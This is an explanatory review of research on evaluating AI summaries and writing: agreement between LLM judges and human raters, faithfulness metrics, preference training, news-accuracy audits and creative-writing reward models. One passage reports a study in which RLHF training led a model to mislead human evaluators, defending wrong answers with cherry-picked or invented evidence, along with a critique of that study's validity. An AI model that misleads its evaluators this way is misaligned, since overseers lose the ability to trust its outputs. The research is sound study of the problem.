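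$$r_{\text{system}} = \mathrm{Corr}_j\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^j,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^j\right)$$

A summary-level test correlates the scores within each article and then averages the correlations:

$$r_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{Corr}_j\left(x_i^j,\ z_i^j\right)$$

Both correlations run from −1 to 1. System-level figures tend to be higher because a metric's mistakes on single summaries partly cancel out over a hundred articles. They are useful for choosing between finished systems. The summary-level figure matters more for preference training, since best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both depend on how well the metric ranks different summaries of the same article.

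### Whose ratings?

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the open model Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) as the judge to grade all the SummEval summaries. Averaged over the four criteria, its grades correlated at 0.55 with the expert panel's and at 0.04 with the crowdworker panel's.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, which suggests they weren't simply careless. One crowdworker's ratings correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. The crowd's ratings varied with the article, but hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary. The system accounts for about 1% of the variation in the crowd's ratings and 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts'. Perhaps the crowdworkers were rating the news stories rather than the summaries, but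 Narayanan does not identify the cause. It was also easier for the experts to agree with each other, because in a second round they could see their colleagues' first scores.

A judge 64 times larger than the smallest in the test agreed much better with the experts (0.55 against 0.13), but no better with the crowd. A developer's figure for how well a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless readers know who those humans were.

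In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with the experts on a fifth of the same summaries. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and a negative number means systematic disagreement. The columns for Qwen2.5 give correlations, so they can't be compared with the other two, which give alpha.

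| Criterion | Qwen2.5 and experts | Qwen2.5 and crowd | Gemma 3 and experts | Qwen 3.5 and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The judges may have failed on fluency because the rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. Alpha, unlike a correlation, also penalises a judge that marks everything down. The judges' internal activations did contain information about fluency. When Haldar and colleagues trained a small classifier on those activations and 1,280 expert ratings, its agreement on fluency was between 0.56 and 0.60. On consistency, Gemma 3's own grades had higher agreement than the classifier's.

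Comparisons between judges and people often make the judge seem closer to human performance than it is. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), a judge of coverage correlated at 0.71 with the average of three annotators, while pairs of annotators correlated at 0.72 to 0.78. The gap looks small because an average of three people is less noisy than one person and so easier to predict. A fourth annotator as good as the others would correlate with that average at about 0.83.

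As judges, frontier models come closer to people on broad questions. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked crowdworkers and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rank human summaries against the models' own. The crowdworkers ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and the models did so in 70% to 95%, excluding each model's rankings of its own summaries. Both groups found the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but the crowdworkers found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly more coherent.

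Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall vote hides this trade-off and overrates fluent models. The worry is reasonable, but their experiment does not support it, because the overall rankings also favoured the human summaries. Better human-written references are a simpler explanation for the contrast with 2020, when labellers preferred the trained models' summaries to those Reddit users had written hastily.

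### Mostly news, mostly faithfulness

Dai and colleagues list 15 collections of human ratings for testing summary metrics. Nine test only faithfulness, the degree to which a summary says only what its source supports. That focus is understandable, because by 2024 models wrote fluently but still made things up. Seven of the collections cover only news, so a metric can have an excellent record even if no one has tested it on a contract or a patient's notes.

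Metrics that work on news do not reliably work on other kinds of text. In one comparison that Dai and colleagues cite, metrics that check a summary against its source had correlations with human judgements of 0.45 to 0.59 on news, but −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts. Some of these metrics first extract the names of people and places from the article, which helps little when the important terms are drugs and doses.

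They also object that the experts in most of these projects are people with experience in summarisation or language technology, not people who write or read such summaries for a living. The instructions cover types of linguistic error, and the definitions leave out the reader. A summary of a consultation may be clear to a doctor but useless to the patient. Bulleted news highlights get low marks for coherence, though they may be what a news website needs.

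Language-model judges can also disagree with experts about long documents. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected expert judgements on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, whereas earlier tests of judges mostly used texts of a few hundred. On pairs of clinical reviews, seven judge set-ups picked the one that experts found more insightful between 41% and 57% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding a rubric made all seven slightly worse. On a set of Chinese research reports, a rubric improved all seven, from between 38% and 60% to around 70%. Without expert judgements on the documents in question, a developer could not have predicted whether a rubric would help.

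### Reward models as metrics

Gehrmann regards reward models as metrics and argues that the people who build them keep running into problems that metric researchers had already met. Around 2016 to 2018, several groups used word-overlap metrics as the reward in reinforcement learning and got disfluent text full of high-scoring words. They responded by mixing in imitation training and moving to metrics that compare meaning. When OpenAI tested its reward model on summaries in 2020, it compared the model with ROUGE but not with any of the newer metrics. The InstructGPT paper two years later did not evaluate its reward model.

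To measure the separation, Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of their citations went to the other field. The count is rough because it relies on keywords such as "metric" and "reward" in titles and abstracts. He also ran two small experiments to test whether researchers lost anything by not reading the other field's papers, which citation counts can't show.

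In one comparison, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters was tested on a task designed for reward models, picking the better of two translations. On the hard pairs, it beat GPT-4o for translations into Chinese (86% against 80%) and German (68% against 61%), but trailed it by 12 and 18 points for translations into English. In the other comparison, language models judged whether an article supported a summary. Their judgments, including those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with human ones at 0.42 to 0.50. An older metric trained for this purpose reached 0.59, but it had a considerable advantage because it had learned from ratings in the same collection.

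These results support a modest version of the argument, that a developer who needs a reward for one narrow task should try that task's existing metrics before building something new. The two reasoning models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. If both models judge by the same features of the text, adding a second model as a safeguard helps less than adding a second person.

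### What students wanted from a summary

All these tests use criteria that researchers chose. In *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020) surveyed users instead, in this case students at Dutch universities. Of the 118 who began the survey, 82 finished. The researchers asked about "pre-made" summaries, which could come from a teacher, a fellow student or a computer, so that opinions about machines would not affect the answers. The 78% of students who had recently used such a summary described it from memory, and most of the others described one they could imagine using. The questions covered what the source material was like, what the summary was for and what it looked like.

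The summaries students described differed from the standard research task, a paragraph of plain text about a single news article. Students summarised anything from short texts to several documents together, and most of the material had headings or other structure that summarisers at the time discarded. Their summaries assumed a lot of prior knowledge. They used a summary for two or three purposes on average, such as refreshing their memory or replacing a chapter before an exam. The vast majority of the summaries had headings, diagrams or special formatting. Of the students who described a real summary, 87% suggested improvements, and many wanted more tables and figures, more examples, or more attention to the parts they personally found difficult. Students who imagined a summary more often wanted one that criticised its sources or related them to each other.

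About half said it would not matter whether a person or a machine wrote the summary if the quality was the same. When asked which they would trust more, they chose the human-written one significantly more often.

The participants were a small group from one country, and chatbots can now easily do some of what they wanted. Two of their most popular ideas for a digital assistant were adding detail on request and answering questions about the text. But the evaluation method that ter Hoeve and colleagues proposed is still unusual. The evaluator imagines a specific task, such as preparing for an exam, and says which of two summaries has the more useful style, format or coverage for that task.

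### Readers with questions of their own

In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, ask questions from their own work. For each question, two models summarized the relevant research abstracts, with and without a description of the reader. The volunteers then made 420 choices between summaries.

No metric predicted readers' choices much better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.03 to 0.17 for the traditional metrics and from −0.18 to 0.16 for the LLM judges. Giving a judge the reader's background and needs did not help. Yet the choices weren't random, since readers preferred DeepSeek-V3.1 to Llama 3.3 in 68 of the 93 first-round comparisons between the two models. Always picking DeepSeek would therefore have predicted their choices better than the metrics did.

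The test put the metrics at a disadvantage in some ways. There was no reference summary, so ROUGE was calculated against the titles of the retrieved papers. One of the two judges, Llama 3.3, may have favoured its own writing, and the other was a small model. Stronger judges might do better. But Cachola and colleagues also ran a simpler check, adding up to five sentences from unrelated documents to the end of a summary. ROUGE-1 fell with each added sentence, while the Llama judge's grade for informativeness tended to rise.

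### Does the summary help?

A task-based test, or extrinsic evaluation, measures how well people can do a task with a summary, rather than which summary they like. Results depend on the task. Pu (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, found that summaries helped people more when they were judging a text as a whole, for example to classify it, than when they were answering questions about it. Automatic metrics tracked usefulness well only for question answering.

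The most informative recent test is *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 50 people without medical training to read summaries of six medical reviews each. Three were plain-language summaries that the reviews' authors or editors had written. For the other three, participants first put questions to a chatbot, which wrote a summary based on those questions. Participants then answered comprehension questions that medical annotators had chosen.

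Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower. Readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity of explanation and coherence.

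Despite what those averages suggest, readers who gave higher ratings did not understand more, and no correlation between ratings and understanding was larger than 0.08. With 50 people, the data would still fit a true correlation of up to about 0.35, and the many perfect scores in the personalised condition would have made one harder to detect. Even so, the result counts against any metric validated on readers' ratings. The comparison of the summaries themselves is harder to interpret, because people always read the personalised ones second, after a conversation that may have taught them something.

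Other comprehension tests have had mixed results. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025) found that people understood human-written summaries better than a model's, although they rated the two about the same. PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication boosts public trust in scientists* describes an experiment with 250 participants. The AI summaries used simpler language, and their readers did better on quizzes, according to SciComm Bites.

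It is harder to show that summaries save readers time. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. They took 9.45 minutes on average with a model's summary beside the records and 10.30 minutes with the records alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study was small enough that it could have missed a real saving of two minutes per patient, which would matter a great deal in a clinic.

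Task-based tests are hard to run because each one needs people with time to spare and a task with a measurable result. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) suggest replacing the people with models. They had three experienced investors and three language models trade shares using only a daily market report, written by either financial journalists or GPT-4o. With the end-of-day reports, all three models predicted prices best from the journalists' version, at 59% to 66% correct. All three people did better with GPT-4o's reports on companies the journalists had picked, at 53% to 57%, than with the journalists' version, at 42% to 51%. A developer who had tested these reports on models would therefore have chosen the journalists' version, which gave two of the three people their worst results, although the sample covers only 30 days of trading.

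## How are summarisers trained to stay faithful to the source?

Labellers have to check the article to tell whether a summary is true, because "The council approved the plan on Monday" reads just as well as "The council rejected the plan on Monday". They could quickly check the sentences that the 2019 models copied from the source, but once a model paraphrases, an invented detail loses it votes only if a labeller notices.

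Suppose one summary is fluent but contains a false detail, and another is accurate but clumsy. Labellers who notice the error pick the accurate summary, and those who miss it pick the fluent one 70% of the time. If 20% of labellers notice, the accurate summary gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes will score the fluent summary higher. The accurate summary wins a majority only if more than about 29% of labellers notice the error.

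Developers therefore add training signals that compare the summary with its source. These signals have raised faithfulness scores a lot, although in the experiments below another model nearly always did the scoring.

### What votes can miss

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained two small summarisers on Reddit posts, one using OpenAI's human comparisons from 2020 and the other using a larger language model's choices between summaries. The second method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People preferred the human-trained summariser to a supervised model 73% of the time and the AI-trained one 71% of the time. When people compared the two directly, they chose each half the time.

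The researchers then read some of the summaries and found a few cases where the human-trained model had added a plausible detail missing from the post, such as the poster being 20 years old, and the AI-trained model had not. But several of the AI-trained model's summaries also added something unsupported, ending with "How do I get over this?" when the posts did not ask that question. A blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between the two models. Lee and colleagues chose the labelling prompt that best reproduced human choices, so there is no strong reason to expect model labels to be more faithful than human ones in general.

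Better evidence comes from *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2025), which compared models before and after training on people's overall preferences between Reddit summaries. AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports the summary on a scale up to 100, fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART (an older summarisation model with 406 million parameters), from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for Llama 3.2. A second metric, FactCC, fell for BART and Llama but rose slightly for GPT-J.

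Training might also make errors harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had a model answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. Evaluators could read the passage, had three minutes per answer, and earned double pay for a correct verdict. Training the model against a reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers raised the share of its answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points, but barely changed its accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 70.2% of its answers after training, up from 46.7% before. The trained model often supported these wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

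Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code, and they report serious faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The policy was given an extract that, in 86% to 88% of examples, was too short to work out the answer from. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the short extracts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

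They repeated only one of the three original experiments and did not rerun the human study. The evaluators in 2024 had the passage and still approved most of the wrong answers, so there is still evidence that people miss well-argued errors. But the claim that ordinary preference training produces such errors is much weaker than it first appeared. Anyone training a summariser should at least make sure that both the policy and the reward model receive the whole source.

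### How the metrics check a summary

Factual-consistency metrics compare a summary with its source, and many of them use entailment. A natural language inference model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second must be true if the first is. Early metrics fed the whole article into such a model and performed poorly. Newer ones split the source into segments *d<sub>j</sub>* and the summary into sentences *s<sub>i</sub>*, then combine the results, for instance like this:

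$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ e(d_j, s_i)$$

Here *e* is the estimated probability that a segment entails a sentence. Each sentence gets the score of the segment that supports it best, and the metric averages over the *n* sentences. AlignScore (2023) is similar but replaces the inference model with one trained on several related tasks, including question answering and fact verification, to estimate how well one text supports another.

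Averaging sentence scores can hide an error. A summary with three sentences scoring 0.96 and a false one scoring 0.04 averages 0.73, which beats a summary of four true but loosely worded sentences scoring 0.70 each. The formula can also penalise a true sentence when no single segment of the source supports it. For example, "She resigned a week after the vote" may depend on two dates in different parts of an article. And because any sentence entails itself, training a model hard on such a score pushes it back towards copying.

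Metrics based on question answering start from key phrases in the summary. For each phrase, one model writes a question that the phrase answers, another answers it from the source, and the metric checks whether the answers match. This catches a wrong name or date. But for the false council summary, the questions would be something like "Who approved the plan on Monday?" and "When did the council approve the plan?" A model reading the article could easily answer "the council" and "Monday", and the summary would pass because the false verb is in the question rather than the answer. These metrics are also slow, since each check involves several models.

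Embedding metrics are cheaper, but they have the same trouble with "approved" and "rejected" on a source as on a reference.

Different metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders. On Reddit posts, AlignScore gives the supervised GPT-J 89.6 and the supervised BART 84.9, while FactCC, an older classifier trained to detect inconsistencies, gives GPT-J 30.9 and BART 43.2. A developer who trains a model on one of these metrics may also be training it on that metric's mistakes.

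### Training on two metrics that agree

Ye and colleagues try to filter out some of those mistakes by using two metrics and discarding every pair on which the metrics disagree. The method needs only source documents, not human labels or reference summaries.

First, the model writes two summaries of each document that differ by only a few words, so a preference between them is more likely to concern a fact than style. One summary comes from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial summaries and extends them in parallel. The other is either the second-ranked summary from the same search or one produced by greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token.

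Two metrics then score both summaries against the source. SBERTScore compares sentence embeddings, and SummaC uses entailment. Their scales aren't comparable, so the researchers record only which summary each metric scored higher. They discard the pair if the metrics disagree, which happened with between 27% and 37% of pairs. They then train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

The filter could make the labels more accurate. If each metric identified the more faithful summary 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 32% of pairs, and the labels they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. But their mistakes are probably correlated, since both metrics give higher scores to sentences that resemble the source, so the accuracy of the agreed labels would be lower than 94%.

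The researchers tested the method on XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, and on Reddit posts. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Model and dataset | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSUM | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 36.4 → 33.9 |
| GPT-J, XSUM | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 25.0 → 22.3 |
| Llama 3.2, XSUM | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 19.2 → 18.3 |
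| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), XSUM | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 14.8 → 14.0 |
| BART, Reddit | 84.9 → 94.2 | 43.2 → 65.6 | 25.8 → 22.4 |
| GPT-J, Reddit | 89.6 → 93.8 | 30.9 → 46.0 | 26.8 → 22.3 |
| Llama 3.2, Reddit | 91.4 → 93.5 | 73.7 → 84.1 | 15.6 → 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), Reddit | 89.1 → 90.9 | 66.7 → 75.8 | 15.8 → 15.1 |

The largest gain was BART's on XSUM, probably largely because BART started with a low score. Some human-written summaries in XSUM contain details that the article does not support, and BART and GPT-J had both been trained to imitate those summaries. Llama and DeepSeek had not, and they started more than 20 points higher. The fall in ROUGE-L is also less worrying because a model that stops inventing details will match these reference summaries less closely.

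The labels mattered. An earlier method from 2024 assumes that the beam-search summary is the better one. Using that assumption to label BART's beam-search and greedy pairs on XSUM lowered AlignScore to 36.3, whereas using the metrics' labels on the same kind of pairs raised it to 86.1. Similar pairs also worked better than dissimilar ones. AlignScore reached only 72.0 when the second summary came from random sampling and shared much less wording with the first.

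The filter helped less consistently. For BART on XSUM, training on SummaC alone gave 79.7, combining the two metrics without the filter gave 78.5, and adding the filter gave 86.6. But across all 16 combinations of model, dataset and type of pair, the filter raised AlignScore in 11 and lowered it in five, including all four combinations for BART and GPT-J on Reddit.

The researchers used neither AlignScore nor FactCC to label the training pairs, so the models did not train directly on the scores in the table. AlignScore is not fully independent of the labelling, though, because it and SummaC both check for support segment by segment, and an error that one misses may well get past the other. FactCC scores rose in all eight rows, which is reassuring because FactCC was built differently. The researchers also reported the better of two training runs for each model, which matters little for BART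 but could account for part of DeepSeek's gain of 0.7 on XSUM.

GPT-4o mini did not judge the more faithful summaries to be better overall. In 500 comparisons per model and dataset, it preferred the newly trained model's summary to the earlier one between 39% and 51% of the time. In five of the eight cases, the shortfall from 50% is too large to be chance. GPT-4o mini's explanations and the summaries themselves suggest that the trained models left out details. Some of those details were unnecessary, but leaving things out is also an easy way to avoid errors. For example, a summary of a landlord's letter can be faithful even if it omits the date the rent is due. Faithfulness scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of coverage and, ideally, judgments from human readers, which this experiment did not collect.

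Ye and colleagues tried a more direct method early on, using the metrics' raw scores as the reward. They found that this training often destroyed abilities the model already had, unless both the model and the metric were large.

### Summaries of conversations

Faithfulness is harder when the source is a conversation, because the facts are spread over several speakers who hint, change their minds and leave things unsaid. A summariser may report a real promise but attribute it to the wrong person. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tackle this in *Beyond Overlap Metrics* by training a model to reason about a dialogue before summarising it.

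A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, first writes out its reasoning about each training dialogue. A smaller Qwen model learns to imitate ordinary summaries, then summaries preceded by this reasoning. In the last stage it writes four summaries per dialogue, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable. The reward has four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{BERTScore}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{ROUGE}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{principle}}$$

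The length term rewards summaries about as long as the reference. For the "principle" term, a model grades the summary against a rubric that gives 40% to key information, 30% to correct inference about attitudes and motives, 20% to faithfulness and 10% to conciseness. If all four terms use the same scale, the faithfulness criterion makes up only about 7% of the total reward, although the inference criterion also penalises fabrication.

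The principle term still had a large effect on SAMSum, a collection of English messenger chats. Faithfulness here is the share of a summary's claims that a separate detection model classifies as supported by the chat. Another reward model produces the preference score.

| SAMSum summaries | Faithfulness | Preference score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 0.755 | 0.497 | – |
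| Without reasoning, no principle term | 0.666 | 0.444 | 48.9 |
| Without reasoning, principle term | 0.796 | 0.556 | 47.4 |
| With reasoning, no principle term | 0.685 | 0.488 | 50.8 |
| With reasoning, principle term | 0.835 | 0.668 | 49.8 |

Adding the principle term to the reward raised faithfulness by 0.13 to 0.15, while writing out reasoning first added only 0.02 to 0.04.

It is unclear how much of the gain a reader would notice. Linguists wrote the reference summaries, yet the detector rejected about a quarter of the claims in them. Some of those claims may be wrong, but a detector that requires explicit support will also reject sound inferences, such as reading "ugh, fine" as agreement. A model can therefore raise its score by making more literal statements. No people rated the summaries, so the finding that the trained model beats the human references rests on automatic scoring alone.

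The results on CSDS, a set of Chinese customer-service dialogues, provide very little evidence about faithfulness because the detector does not work on Chinese and Mei and colleagues left out the principle term. For the larger Qwen model, ROUGE-1 rose from 51.1 to 59.1 and BERTScore from 77.3 to 83.6, but both metrics were part of the reward. When BERTScore was the only reward, it rose by about as much, but ROUGE-1 fell to 48.4. The paper also reports identical ROUGE and BERTScore figures for six GPT models on the Chinese and English datasets, which must be a mistake, so its comparisons with those models are best ignored.

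### How faithful are AI news summaries in use?

The largest audit by broadcasters is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. They requested answers based on their own reporting where possible, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising.

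They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant problems would be about 34%.

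The 45% covers much more than false statements, though people sometimes read it as the rate at which AI misreports the news. An answer could fail on sourcing because it gave no link. The EBU's press release (2025) also lists outdated information among the accuracy errors, and a faithful summary of an old article can be out of date.

One of Gemini's answers combined these problems. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact and altered a quotation from it. It linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Better training on faithfulness might have fixed the quotation, but choosing a suitable source is a different skill. Answers about fast-moving stories, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, had problems far more often than answers to simple factual questions.

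The BBC had run a similar test for a report published in February 2025. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's tests with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% in the second round compared with 3% in the first. The raters were journalists whose organisations compete with these assistants for readers, which could bias their ratings, but it is harder to attribute the improvement to that bias because the BBC's journalists rated both rounds.

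The assistants have since moved to much newer models, and broadcasters don't seem to have audited them again. DW's page on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

The British charity Full Fact has started its own benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about contested subjects such as asylum support. But some chatbots presented old figures as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

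Both projects test whole assistants, which have to find their sources as well as summarise them. Someone who pastes in an article to be summarised avoids the search and should see fewer errors than these figures suggest. Even without a search, crowdworkers in Liu and colleagues' comparison found human summaries more faithful than those of frontier models.

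## Whose judgement does a reward model for creative writing learn?

A story has no source text to check it against, so a reward model for fiction can only learn what some group of people liked. Its scores depend on who those people were and which texts they compared. Researchers have mostly used readers' upvotes, professional writers' edits and trained annotators' ratings. A model that predicts one of these well may do no better than chance on another.

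### Upvotes from Reddit

Judgements that readers have already made are the cheapest to collect. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post ideas for stories, others write the stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. It uses 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

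Raw upvotes favour early stories, which have more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes had appeared later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they sorted these pairs by difference in length and discarded some until, at each difference, the preferred story was shorter as often as it was longer.

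Pruning for length may discard real preferences, since a longer story can be better because it has more in it. But a reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs without this step picked the longer story in most pairs and reached only 70% on the test set. Another, trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times, reached 65%. The test pairs had gone through the same corrections as the LitBench training set, which gives models trained on that set some advantage in the comparison.

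The best reward model trained on LitBench, with eight billion parameters, agreed with the upvotes on 78% of test pairs. A generative reward model that only answered "A" or "B" did equally well. Among LLM judges without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 73%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 70%, while two small open models scored 58% and 60%. The trained models were trained on tens of thousands of examples of the forum's preferences, so their five-point lead over Claude is not large.

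Accuracy fell to 72% when the generative reward model had to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise to judgements of literary quality. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to reason from explanations written by GPT-4.1, which was right only 70% of the time.

The researchers read 50 pairs of stories to see what readers were rewarding. Winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, such as one about a tyrannical queen who defeats her opponents through absurd politeness. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, and bad grammar was not usually the problem. These are the tastes of people scrolling through a forum whose users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, according to the surveys that Fein and colleagues cite. People also upvote for social reasons that have little to do with the writing.

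The reward model matched readers' preferences less well on stories written by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowdworkers compared the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They preferred the higher-scored story 57% of the time and the other 41%. Claude's preferences did no better than chance, so the training had some effect. Still, the best and worst of 64 drafts should be easier to tell apart than two ordinary forum stories, on which the reward model had been 78% accurate. Either much of what it learned does not apply to AI-written stories, or the drafts were too similar for readers to have a strong preference.

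*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model on the LitBench pairs to measure creativity. A high score from this model means that a story resembles those that won upvotes on one forum.

### Edits by professional writers

A model learns little about good writing from a vote between two bad paragraphs, but professional writers can improve a bad paragraph. The LAMP corpus contains 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by language models, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph, removing clichés, ornate phrasing and needless explanation, and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

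In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,000 of these paragraphs to train Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM). The best version learned both to pick the edited paragraph and to predict the writers' scores. It outperformed the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama models that they also trained.

For testing, they combined five existing datasets into a Writing Quality Benchmark of 4,729 judgements. The table shows how often each system picked the preferred text, in per cent. Pangram is a commercial AI detector, so its pick is whichever text looked less like AI output.

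| Dataset | Texts compared | Labels | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | Expert | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | AI and AI, human and AI | Expert | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP test set | AI and AI, AI and edited AI | Expert | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Human and human | Expert | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
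| LM Arena | AI and AI | Crowd | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

OpenAI's o1 averaged 52% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46%, so most of the LLM judges were near or below chance, with the newer o3 as the exception. An AI detector, which does not measure the quality of prose, scored higher than all of the LLM judges.

Much of WQRM's lead comes from Synthetic Mirror. The detector's perfect score on that dataset implies that the human text is always the right answer, so a model only needs to recognise AI writing. Without Synthetic Mirror, WQRM averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. WQRM's clearest remaining advantage is on the LAMP test set, which resembles its training data. On that set, all the LLM judges picked the text that the writers judged worse more often than the text they judged better.

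Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM on new texts. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 drafts, a model trained on the LAMP edits produced 20 revisions of each, and WQRM picked the best. Nine writers, recruited through leading US creative writing programmes, then ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen revision and WQRM's choice. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions rather than from revising itself.

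WQRM's scores matched the experts' preferences on 66% of comparisons overall, and on 72% of those where the two scores were more than a point apart. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above three points. A developer can therefore rely on WQRM to choose between two texts when the gap in their scores is large, but should not when it is small.

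For a later version of WQRM, prize juries and magazine editors in effect supplied some of the labels. The researchers wanted to score accomplished human prose, which LAMP does not contain, so they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and gave each a score of 10. They also added 80 paragraphs that creative writing students had published in literary magazines and gave each 7.5. The retrained model's median score was 8.9 for award-winning authors and 4.8 to 6.6 for language models working from short prompts. Nobody had rated the added paragraphs individually, so the result shows that the model can recognise the kind of prose that juries and editors favour.

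### Why LLM judges pass one test and fail another

LLM judges score around 70% on LitBench and often below 50% on the Writing Quality Benchmark. The main difference is who wrote the texts. People wrote both stories in each LitBench pair, while many pairs in the Writing Quality Benchmark compare a human text with an AI one. A judge's bias towards AI writing can therefore lower its score on the Writing Quality Benchmark but not on LitBench.

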